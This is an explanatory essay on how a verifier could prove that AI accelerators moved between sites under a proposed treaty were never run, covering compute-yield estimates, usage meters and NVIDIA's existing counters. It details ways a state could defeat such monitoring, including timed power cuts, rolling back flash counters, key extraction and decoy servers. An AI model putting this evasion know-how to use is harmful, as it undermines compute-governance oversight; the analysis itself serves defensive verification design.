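# Proving that an AI chip was not operated between leaving one site and arriving at another

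## What has to be proved, and to whom

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI workloads, such as a data-centre GPU, together with its package and board. Proposals for international agreements on AI tend to focus on counting and monitoring accelerators, because developing the largest AI systems takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the general approach as finding out where the chips are at some starting point, then keeping them under monitoring. Moving the chips interrupts that monitoring. A state could secretly run them on the way, and the problem is how anyone could later establish, from evidence in the chips themselves, that it did not.

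Suppose a flood forces a state to move 3,000 accelerators from a data centre to a monitored site in another province. Inspectors from a rival state counted the chips before the flood and count them again when the crates arrive ten days later, but they saw only part of the journey. The first state, which has physical possession of the chips during the interval, is the holder. It declares that the chips ran nothing during that time. The rival state is the verifier, and it has no reason to take the holder's word.

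### The draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that covers this case. There are two versions, worded somewhat differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

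Article V obliges states to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days, so a lot of hardware would move at once. A state must give at least 14 days' notice of each transfer, and no transfer may proceed unless inspectors have had the opportunity to observe it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a central technical body must also approve the move. In an emergency, the state need only report the transfer as soon as practicable, and verification comes afterwards. The flood falls under this rule, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the ten days from what they find at the end. Ordinary transfers could leave gaps too, because an "opportunity to observe" might mean an escort for the whole route or only one inspector at each loading dock.

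The draft caps the size of AI training runs, and Article VII covers how owners use their chips. If inspectors cannot be sufficiently sure that hardware is not doing prohibited work, the owner must power it off. Inspectors, or some other approved mechanism, must then continually verify that it is not operating. This clause could apply to a great many chips. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass today's monitoring technology, which leaves a choice between continuous on-site monitoring and switching the chips off until the technology matures. They estimate that this will take two to five years for the better security designs, a figure taken from a 2024 report by Aarne and co-authors. The same proof may therefore have to cover chips stored for years as well as chips in transit for days.

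All this is a proposal. No such treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for one is also missing. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China, but nobody has released details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. That understanding does not cover the movement of chips, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

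### What travels with the chip

A verifier can draw on several sources of evidence at a monitored site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including taps on the network links between chips, sensors on the power supply, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. The taps and power sensors are installed in the building, so they stay behind when the chips leave. An intelligence service might still notice a convoy that stops for a week beside a large electricity supply, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective that layer is.

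The chip's own security features travel with it, but they are of no use while it is off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that chips in shipping or storage cannot answer cryptographic challenges, so a system that locates chips by the delay in their replies would miss any diversion in transit. Because an unpowered chip cannot report that it is off, the verifier has to get the evidence after the journey, from data stored in the chip or from any changes that use made to the silicon.

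The processor and its fast memory sit in one package, which is mounted on a board with circuits that regulate its voltage. The board connects to a host server, a more or less ordinary computer that starts the accelerators, loads programs onto them and feeds them data. With eight accelerators to a server, the 3,000 in the example fill 375 servers. Suitable hosts are much easier to get than accelerators, so a holder could leave the original servers untouched in their crates, move the accelerator boards into other machines and run them there.

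Firmware is the low-level software that starts the device, sets its clock speeds and enforces the maker's limits. The device may also have a usage meter, a circuit or firmware routine that records power-on time, clock cycles, energy or operations. Most of the memory in an accelerator is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off, so the meter has to store its total in non-volatile memory. This could be flash, often a separate component on the board, which a person with the right equipment can rewrite. It could also be a row of eFuses, one-time-programmable bits on the chip itself that are meant to be impossible to reset. Designers use such parts to build a monotonic counter, a stored number that can go up but not down.

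The cryptography uses pairs of matching keys. A private key produces a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. An accelerator keeps its private key in the root of trust, the small part of the chip that also checks the first code to run. An attestation is a statement by the device about its own state, signed with that key. The verifier sends a nonce, a new random number, and the chip signs it along with the reading, so the verifier can detect a recording of an old answer because it would contain a different number.

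A valid signature shows which key signed a reading, and a correct nonce shows that the signature is new. The reading itself can still be false, or it can be an old one that somebody copied back into memory before it was signed.

### Off, idle or working

"Not operated" can mean that a chip drew no current between the two inspections, or only that it ran no workload, even if it was powered on with its clock running and its firmware loaded. The verifier ultimately cares about the second condition, called dormancy, because the holder gains computation only when a workload runs. A chip that a warehouse technician switched on for five minutes to check for water damage was still dormant.

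A rule that the chip was never powered is probably easier to check than one that allows idling. If no power is allowed, any switch-on is a breach, and the meter needs to record little else. If idling is allowed, the meter has to distinguish it from light work, and the holder can dispute where the line falls. The draft treaty applies the no-power rule to hardware under Article VII. However, this strict rule can cause false alarms. If one chip in a thousand powers up briefly for some innocent reason, an honest shipper sending 3,000 chips would have about three flagged, and accusing another government of cheating is a serious step.

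Nor can the verifier simply look for an unchanged reading, because taking the reading requires power. Write M₀ for the signed meter reading at departure, M₁ for the reading at arrival, and a for the amount that the two sides agree the inspections themselves add. The chip passes as unpowered if

M₁ − M₀ ≤ a.

Any slack in *a* allows the holder that much undetected use, so the arrival test should be short and the same every time.

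### Five conditions

The inequality is easy to check. It is evidence about the journey only if five conditions hold.

1. The chip that arrives is the chip that left. Otherwise the holder can deliver a dummy and keep the real one running elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment that describes this trick in an export case: men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro allegedly staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. Because stickers are so easy to forge, they suggest attestation from a powered-on chip as the stronger check.

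2. The meter records every kind of operation. It has to work under old firmware and in factory test modes, and with a host server that the verifier has never seen. A meter that counts only the jobs passing through the maker's standard software would miss a holder who wrote other software.

3. The record survives loss of power. This sounds trivial, but the holder chooses when to pull the plug. If the meter saved its total once an hour, the holder could cut the power after 59 minutes, start again, and repeat this for ten days without adding anything to the stored total.

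4. Nobody can lower the record or put another in its place. A holder who copies the contents of a flash component before the journey, and writes them back afterwards, has a meter that shows the departure reading.

5. The signing key never left the chip. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security issue for chips that attest to their location, since whoever extracted the key could fake the location. Usage is no different. With the key on a laptop, the holder can sign any reading, with any nonce, while the chip itself is busy somewhere else.

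The proof fails if any one of these five conditions fails. A verifier who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77% sure of all five together (0.95⁵). They are not independent, however. Someone who extracts the key defeats the fifth condition and could also use the key to create a false identity and a false record, so the first and fourth may fail too. The conditions also have to hold for different periods. The meter has to be sound for ten days, whereas the key must have stayed secret ever since the factory put it there.

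### Record, trace or prevent

Recording use in a meter is the most direct strategy, and all five conditions apply to it as they stand.

A verifier could also rely on physical traces. Transistors change slightly with use, so a chip that ran heavy workloads for ten days might measurably differ from one that sat in a crate. Such a trace needs no battery, firmware or signing key, and losing power does not erase it. The first condition still applies, because the verifier must compare the chip with earlier measurements of the same chip. The second applies in a different form: the change must be large enough to detect after the shortest period of use that matters. Forging the trace would mean altering the silicon, or at least the measurement.

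The last approach is to make the chip impossible to use during the move. The chip cannot compute without an operating licence, a signed message limited by time or by amount of use, and the verifier arranges for the licence to run out before the crates leave. The claim to be proved is then that nobody could have run the chip, rather than that nobody did. Most of the earlier conditions still apply in a different form. The lock must cover every mode of operation and hold when the power comes back, and the holder must be unable to return the chip to the state it was in while the licence was valid. The key that signs licences must also stay secret, though it can be kept far from the chip. Scher and colleagues include a related measure in their list of possible verification methods, a remote means of disabling chips where compliance cannot be verified.

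A verifier could use all of these together, and would probably want to, provided that one attack does not defeat them all.

### The holder as adversary

The adversary here is a government, whereas ordinary chip security mostly has to stop thieves, hackers and dishonest customers. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification come from well-resourced state actors, and Baker and colleagues ask for methods that work against states determined to hide non-compliance.

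A state like that has laboratories that can open a package, image the circuits and probe individual wires. It can disturb a chip's voltage or clock at a chosen instant so that the chip skips a step, a technique called fault injection. It can ruin dozens of chips of the same model while it learns. The unobserved interval may last ten days, but the holder may have owned the chips for years beforehand and done its research then, while the verifier perhaps gets a few hours with them on arrival. The holder also controls the chip's whole environment during the journey, because the supply voltage, the temperature and any outside time signal all reach the chip through equipment that the holder can replace.

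To cheat undetected, the holder must also deliver the chips in working order and without tool marks. Claiming that some broke in transit does not help much, since the draft treaty counts broken chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. The attack also has to work on enough of the 3,000 chips to be worth the risk. A method that takes a skilled technician a week per chip is a much smaller threat than a firmware change that a script can apply to the whole shipment overnight.

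A verifier may also distrust the chip's manufacturer. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that China has an emerging supply chain. Under an agreement between the United States and China, a Chinese inspector checking American chips would depend on keys and firmware from an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for evidence that comes from the chip, and this is one reason people dispute how far a verifier should rely on such evidence. A holder might not need a laboratory if the manufacturer was willing to help and had kept copies of the signing keys or could certify new ones.

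## How much computation an unwatched interval could yield

A holder who runs the chips in secret gains computation, and the amount determines how good the evidence of dormancy has to be. A meter that misses an hour of use might be acceptable for a single server and useless for ten thousand chips. The amount comes from a simple formula:

C = N × P × U × T

C is the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications used to measure AI training. N is the number of accelerators, and P is the peak rate of each in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the fraction of the peak achieved in real work, and T is the running time in seconds.

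### What one chip does in a day

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. NVIDIA's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros, which ordinary training does not usually allow. No chip sustains its peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in a calculation of their own and call it realistic but optimistic. At 40%, one H100 running for a day yields

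989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A chip-day is one accelerator running for one day. The 3,000 accelerators in the flood example could run for 30,000 chip-days before they arrived, which would be about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they were H100s.

This could easily be an underestimate. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft treaty counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total, so 8-bit operations count in full and using them doubles the yield to 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip-day.

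Newer chips can do much more computation in the same time. NVIDIA lists its Rubin accelerator as available now, with a peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit work or 17,500 trillion in 8-bit work. At the same 40% utilisation, which is only an assumption for a chip this new, a Rubin yields 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day in 16-bit work and 6.0 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit work. The 8-bit figure is nearly nine times the H100's. A verifier therefore needs to know the model of the chips in the crates as well as the number of chips.

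### The limits in chip-days

MIRI's draft treaty requires approval and monitoring for training runs of 10²² FLOP or more. Post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. MIRI's is one of the four, and the other three are looser. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Separate proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP.

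| Limit (FLOP) | What happens there | H100 chip-days, 16-bit | Rubin chip-days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins (MIRI draft) | 290 | 17 |
| 10²³ | Ban on post-training (MIRI draft) | 2,900 | 170 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training (MIRI draft) | 29,000 | 1,700 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues) or licence (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 290,000 | 17,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 29 million | 1.7 million |

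The chip-days assume 40% utilisation. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so under the MIRI draft even a short gap in the monitoring of a large shipment matters. A short gap would hardly matter under a ban set at 10²⁷ FLOP, because even 100,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach it. A journey would be far shorter than that, but chips could be in storage that long. With 100,000 Rubins doing 8-bit work, the time needed falls to about 17 days.

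*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, and an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. The flood shipment could do roughly a third of the DeepSeek-V3 run in its ten days. That is not enough to train a leading model from scratch, but the holder could save the partly trained model to disk and resume training on the next journey. A verifier should therefore add up the possible yield of all of a state's unwatched intervals instead of judging each one separately.

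Miotti and colleagues also set a strict cap on the speed of computation, at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre sets one at 10²⁰. These are the peak rates of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A holder could break such a rule within seconds of switching the chips on, and a meter that recorded only each chip's total use would not show how many had run together.

### Power, cooling and somewhere to plug in

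T in the formula is running time, which is shorter than the interval because the holder has to drive the chips somewhere, connect them, and pack them up again without leaving marks. If this takes four of the ten days, which is a guess, the 3,000 H100s have six days left and yield about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the draft treaty's limit for training but six times its limit for post-training. A holder who had already equipped a building with cooling, cables and host servers would lose less time. Setting up and dismantling take about as long for a short stay as for a long one, so they protect the verifier on a two-day journey but make almost no difference over a year in storage.

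The building also needs a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip, of which the H100 itself accounts for up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. At that rate, the 3,000 chips would draw about 3 megawatts. For the Rubin, NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 accelerators, which is 2.5 kilowatts each, so 3,000 would need 7.5 megawatts.

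The holder could instead try to run the chips in the trucks. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a commercial containerised data centre, the Vertiv SmartMod, in which 100 H100-equivalents would fit into a 12-metre container. Its two to six cooling units release their heat through condensers outside, so it suits a fixed site better than a moving truck. A convoy would need thirty such containers, each with a generator that can supply 100 kilowatts, and anybody at the loading dock could see that they were not ordinary crates. If the chips did run throughout a twelve-hour drive, the yield would be 1,500 chip-days, or 5 × 10²² FLOP. Running them in a building for six days would yield twelve times as much and be far easier.

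The verifier should therefore worry mainly about a detour to a powered building, or about a false storage site, where the declared warehouse holds dummies and the real chips run somewhere else. Storage is the more serious case because a long interval can make up for a small number of chips. A thousand H100s running for a year would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while drawing only 1 megawatt.

A site of this size is hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, because those have large cooling towers or chiller plants that look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. Their evidence comes mostly from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four is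 a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody should count on detecting the 3-megawatt site in the flood example. Concealing 100,000 H100s would be much harder, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out.

Electricity records would help only a little, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily, as data centres do. The United States has 137 identified mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A holder with access to such a site could switch off the mining machines for a week and run accelerators on the same supply, and the electricity company would see almost no change.

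### Training over slow links

A large training run also needs a network, because the chips normally exchange results after every small step, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. Rebuilding that network in a borrowed warehouse would take time. The holder could avoid much of this work with a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps. The groups then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them, and continue training from the result.

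Groups of chips training a model together can go a long time between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the groups training a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. However, the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging many of them wastes part of the work.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much is lost by splitting the work across small groups of chips. It assumes groups no larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the draft treaty allows outside declared facilities, connected at 100 megabits per second, which is slower than the average American household's download speed. Two groups of 16 H100s exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within about two years, and 34 groups of a related chip, the GH200, reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Only 37% of the operations in the larger run are as useful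 as they would have been in a single cluster, and the hardware costs about three times as much as a cluster that could do the same job. Slowing the connections to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP from about $31 million to $2.8 billion.

Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so its estimates extrapolate far beyond those experiments. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is still well above the draft's post-training limit and almost half of its training limit, so the method clearly works at a relevant scale.

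For chips in storage, this means the holder could run them in dozens of ordinary buildings with 16 kilowatts each, instead of finding one building with megawatts of spare power. Slow links are less attractive on a ten-day journey, because the holder has no time to make up for the lost efficiency. Rahman's simulated run with 101 groups keeps only 26% of its efficiency, and the 3,000 chips would form 188 groups. At 26%, six days of running would be worth about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP of ordinary training, though the draft treaty would count all 6.2 × 10²³. A holder in a hurry would probably prefer to bring the original network equipment.

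### Using a model instead of training one

The holder may want to run a finished model rather than train a new one. Running a model, called inference, takes far less hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the top open models (the files containing their parameters) at around 1 terabyte. Thirteen H100s or four Rubins have enough memory to hold these weights, which also fit on a portable drive.

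A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rough assumption, each token costs two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every parameter that the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, this gives

2 × 100 × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

At that rate, 10²² FLOP corresponds to 50 billion tokens. Chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training, because fetching parameters from memory takes up more of their time. At 10% utilisation, the 3,000 H100s could produce about 770 billion tokens in six days, enough for an AI agent to work through 770,000 programming or research tasks at a million tokens each.

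Inference would also be easier to hide. Each small group of chips can run its own copy of the model, so the groups need very little networking between them and the holder can spread them over many buildings. The first group can start running while technicians are still unpacking the last.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on the agreement. Barnett explains that a regime like MIRI's would permit inference on existing systems, on the view that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous, the regime would have to control inference even on small clusters. He is particularly concerned about models that can automate AI research, because they could rapidly improve AI algorithms through inference alone. If an agreement is made after such models exist, inference on a few unwatched servers could matter more than an unfinished training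 run.

Post-training falls between the two. The flood shipment would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP in about a day. Rahman notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two common forms of post-training, are easier to spread over separate sites than the original training. I think a holder with ten days and a copy of a good open model would get more from improving that model than from starting a new one.

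### How sensitive a meter has to be

The same formula gives the most running time that a meter can afford to miss. If L is the limit for the whole shipment, the unrecorded use per chip must stay below

t = L / (N × P × U).

For 10,000 H100s and a limit of 10²² FLOP, this comes to 2,528 seconds, or about 42 minutes per chip. The table gives the same calculation for other limits and faster chips, again for 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

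| Limit for the shipment (FLOP) | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 42 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10²³ | 7 hours | 3.5 hours | 24 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 35 hours | 4 hours |

The 42 minutes have to cover the entire interval, including any slack in the allowance for inspections and any use that the meter loses at power cuts. If the meter loses one minute of use at each cut, the holder would reach the limit after 42 short sessions.

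The 10²² FLOP target is debatable. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, few enough to go unmonitored under the draft treaty, could reach it in 7.3 days using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. A state that wanted to break the rules on this scale would not need to tamper with a shipment. The limit of 10²³ FLOP may therefore be more reasonable for chips in transit, and it allows seven hours per H100 instead of 42 minutes.

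These times also assume that the holder spreads the secret use evenly over all the chips. The holder would do better to defeat the meters on a few chips completely. About 30 H100s, or 1% of the flood shipment, would reach 10²² FLOP in ten days, and two Rubins would be enough if they did 8-bit work. Reaching 10²³ FLOP in that time would take about 290 H100s. A very precise meter is therefore of little use if the holder can disable it on one chip in a hundred, so the verifier has to consider how many chips to check as well as how closely to check them.

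The limits may fall as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The draft treaty would restrict the research behind this progress, but might not stop it entirely. If the limits had to fall threefold every year to keep up, a tolerance of seven hours per chip would shrink to about 16 minutes after three years, much less time than a chip might spend in storage.

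## Counters of power-on time and work done

How well a usage meter can prove that a chip was not operated depends on what the meter counts, how often it saves its total, and who can write to the memory that holds the total.

### Comparing two readings

In its simplest form, the test compares two signed readings and allows only for the inspections themselves. If the holder may also declare some use on the way, the difference between the arrival and departure readings should be

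M₁ − M₀ = d + a + e,

where d is the declared use, a is the inspection allowance as before, and e is whatever remains unexplained.

Suppose the meter, which counts seconds with the power on, shows 41,250,000 at departure, or about 477 days, and 41,250,440 at arrival. The chip stayed on for 200 seconds after the first reading while a technician shut it down, and it took 180 seconds to start and respond at arrival. The holder declared no other time with the power on, so 60 seconds are unexplained. If all 3,000 H100s in the flood shipment had the same discrepancy, the unexplained minute would allow at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than a hundredth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The inspectors could reasonably attribute it to slow start-ups. That shipment would need 2.3 hours of hidden use per chip to reach the threshold, compared with 42 minutes for a shipment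 of 10,000.

The meter does not have to be very accurate, because only the difference between readings matters. If it runs 1% fast, its lifetime total is wrong by nearly five days, but the 440-second difference is wrong by only about four seconds.

The counter needs enough bits that it can't return to its departure reading during the trip. A 32-bit counter of clock cycles, at about 1.8 billion per second, returns to zero every 2.4 seconds, so a holder could run the chip and try to stop it just as the counter reached the departure reading again. A 64-bit counter would take about 325 years to return to zero.

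Some use in transit is innocent. A customs officer may ask to see a server start, or a technician may run diagnostics after a crate falls. The holder should have to declare such events before the arrival reading, since otherwise it could tailor its explanation to the reading. The agreement also needs to cap this use, because two hours of claimed diagnostics on every chip in the flood shipment could hide 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP of other work. A few minutes per chip is probably enough for honest purposes, and longer tests could wait until an inspector is present. The verifier should not expect a new chip's counters to start at zero, because manufacturers run chips for testing before they sell them.

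### What to count

A meter could count any of several quantities.

| Quantity | Use it could miss | Innocent events that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Power-ups | The length of a session; any use of a chip that nobody switched off | Customs checks, failed start-ups |
| Powered seconds | Use while the meter's time source runs slow | Idling, a server left on overnight |
| Clock cycles | Work in parts of the chip that run from a different clock | Idling with the clock on, diagnostics |
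| Energy | Extra work per joule from running at lower voltage | Idling, diagnostics |
| Arithmetic operations | Work in circuits without a counter, or below the counting threshold | Factory stress tests, diagnostics |
| Memory traffic | Work on data small enough to stay inside the processor | Memory tests |

A count of power-ups suits a rule that nobody may switch the chip on at all. It needs very little memory, but it goes up by one whether the chip then runs for five minutes or ten days. It also works only if the chip was off when it left, so the inspectors must see the power go off at departure.

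The number of seconds a chip was powered on limits how much computation it could have done, because a chip that was on for an hour cannot have done more than an hour's work at its peak rate. A count of clock cycles gives a tighter limit when the chip runs below its normal speed. If the holder runs it at half speed for an hour, the cycle count and the most work the chip could have done both fall by half, while the count of seconds stays the same. An H100 can perform roughly 550,000 16-bit operations per cycle at peak, so the verifier can multiply the cycle count by that figure to get the maximum number of operations.

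Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, also chooses clock cycles, for a scheme in which chips stop working once they have used up a licensed allowance. He gives four reasons. Cycles are the closest proxy for time in use, which is a simple basis for regulation. The scheme only has to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't need to track what they compute. All AI chips can count cycles. Most chips probably also have several clocks, which could be checked against each other for signs of tampering. His example allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little over six days at 1.8 billion cycles per second.

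Energy is harder to interpret. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Assuming it draws 70 watts when idle, a chip left idling by mistake for ten hours adds as much to the total as one hour of full work. A holder can also get more computation from each joule by slowing the clock, which allows a lower supply voltage. The energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 20% reduction in voltage saves about 36%.

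Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring what the treaty limits, but the meter has to cover every type of arithmetic circuit and every number format. It may also need a threshold below which it ignores activity as housekeeping. If that threshold were 1% of peak, a holder could run 3,000 H100s at 0.9% of peak for a year and perform 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP without adding to the count. That is more than eight times the draft treaty's limit for post-training. The threshold should therefore apply only to very short periods, and the meter should still add up the activity that falls below it.

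Memory traffic is the amount of data that moves between the processor and the memory in its package. Generating text produces a lot of it, while training does more computation on each piece of data it fetches, so the same number of bytes can correspond to very different amounts of computation. Memory traffic is therefore more useful as a check on another meter than as the main count.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hardware could verifiably measure workload size or operational hours. Hours are enough for a chip that should have been off, and counting power-ups and cycles would cover most cases. Such a meter should also be easier to build than one that measures workload size. Petrie expects his scheme to be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise a particular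 type of work.

### From the clock to the signature

A meter of clock cycles could work in four steps.

1. Sensing. A small circuit connects to the clock that drives the arithmetic units and adds one to a register for every million or so cycles, which is about every half a millisecond.

2. Accumulation. Firmware on a management processor, a small separate core inside the accelerator, reads the register every second and adds the increase to a running total. The register and the running total are both in volatile memory.

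3. Saving. At a fixed interval, the firmware writes the total to non-volatile memory with a serial number that goes up each time. It alternates between two locations, so that a power cut in the middle of a write damages only the newer copy. When the chip next starts, the firmware loads the latest undamaged total and continues from there.

4. Signing. When the verifier asks for a reading, the firmware adds the use since the last save to the stored total. It passes the result to the root of trust, which signs it with the chip's identity, the firmware version and the nonce.

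Each step has a weak point. A holder might tamper with the wires that carry the clock signal in the first step, or write an old total back into memory after the third. The second step is cheaper to attack, because the holder can cut the power without special equipment.

### What a power cut can hide

A holder who cuts the power just before each save can erase almost a whole saving interval, s minutes, every time. Not all of that time is useful, because after each start the chip has to load its driver (the host software that controls it), then a program and a model. Call this loading time r, and the time with the power off between sessions o. The share of the journey that the holder can use without leaving a record is

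(s − r) / (s + o).

The table applies this to the flood shipment with six days of running time. The values of r and o, five minutes each, are guesses.

| Saving interval | Useful work per session | Share of the time | Hidden computation (FLOP) | Power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 55 minutes | 85% | 5.2 × 10²³ | 133 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% | 2.1 × 10²³ | 576 |
| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 9% | 5.6 × 10²² | 785 |
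| 5 minutes | None | 0% | 0 | Not applicable |

The figures are somewhat high, because a training run that stops every few minutes must also copy its progress to disk before each power cut. Even so, saving the counter only once an hour would be almost useless. If the interval between saves is shorter than the loading time, the holder gains nothing by cutting the power before each save, so saving every minute would probably be enough.

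A holder might restart only the management processor and leave the package memory powered, with the model still in it. Loading would then take seconds instead of minutes. To prevent this, the designer should put the running total in a register that survives a restart, or force the chip to clear its memory whenever the meter restarts.

The designer could also have the firmware count use in advance. The firmware would add a whole interval to the stored total before the chip does any work, and another when that one runs out. A power cut would then make the stored total too high instead of too low. Similarly, in Petrie's simplest design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remained of its current allowance. He treats this as an inconvenience for the owner, but it is an advantage for proving dormancy. The drawback of counting in advance is that a two-minute customs check is recorded as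 a full interval. The verifier would therefore have to treat the reading as an upper limit on use and, with ten-minute intervals, allow at least ten minutes for each start during an inspection.

A capacitor on the board could also power one last save after the mains supply fails. However, the holder can remove the capacitor, so this mainly helps an honest owner keep an accurate total.

### How often the memory can take a new total

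Frequent saving wears out flash memory. A whole block of flash must be erased before it can be rewritten, and each block tolerates a limited number of erasures. The limit is commonly on the order of 100,000 for the small flash components that store firmware. At exactly 100,000, if every save erased the same block, saving once a minute would wear it out in 69 days, while saving once an hour would take more than eleven years.

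Writing the totals one after another, and erasing only when the block is full, reduces wear. A block of 4,096 bytes holds 128 records of 32 bytes, so a block that survives 100,000 erases could take 12.8 million saves. That is 24 years at one save a minute, but only about five months at one a second. Spreading the records over sixteen blocks would extend the five months to six and a half years. Wear therefore does not rule out saving every minute, if the designer planned for it.

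eFuses would protect the total better than rewritable flash, but they are scarce. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Since each fuse changes only once, the simplest counter uses up one bit per step, so 200 fuses count to 200. With one step per day of powered time, they would be used up after 200 days. An hourly count over five years of continuous use would need about 44,000 fuses, or 5.5 kilobytes.

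A small reserve of fuses, such as ten, could be enough for a journey. At departure, the inspectors could put the chip into a transport mode that burns one fuse at every power-up, before anything else happens. An honest holder would burn perhaps one or two. A dishonest holder could burn all ten and then run the chip without leaving any further trace, but the ten burnt fuses would already be evidence of a breach. The flash could record how long each session lasted.

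### What NVIDIA's accelerators record today

NVIDIA's accelerators already keep several records of use, which software on the host can read through the NVIDIA Management Library. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for the library's functions, lists an energy total in millijoules. This total covers only the time since the driver was last reloaded, so a holder can clear it by reloading the driver, and it is of no use after a journey with the power off.

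The energy counter may not be precise either. *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a GPU that idled at 32 watts and so should have used 160 joules every five seconds, but its counter rose by only 70 to 100. This is one user's report and the cause is unclear, but an inspector who relied on the counter would want to test it at low power.

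The InfoROM, a flash memory on the board, stores lifetime records. These include the total number of memory errors the chip has detected and what NVIDIA calls the BBX, or black box. Recent versions of the library can return the total number of seconds the GPU has had its driver loaded. NVIDIA added this query between versions 590 and 595, according to its *Change Log*, although the chips may have kept the count before then.

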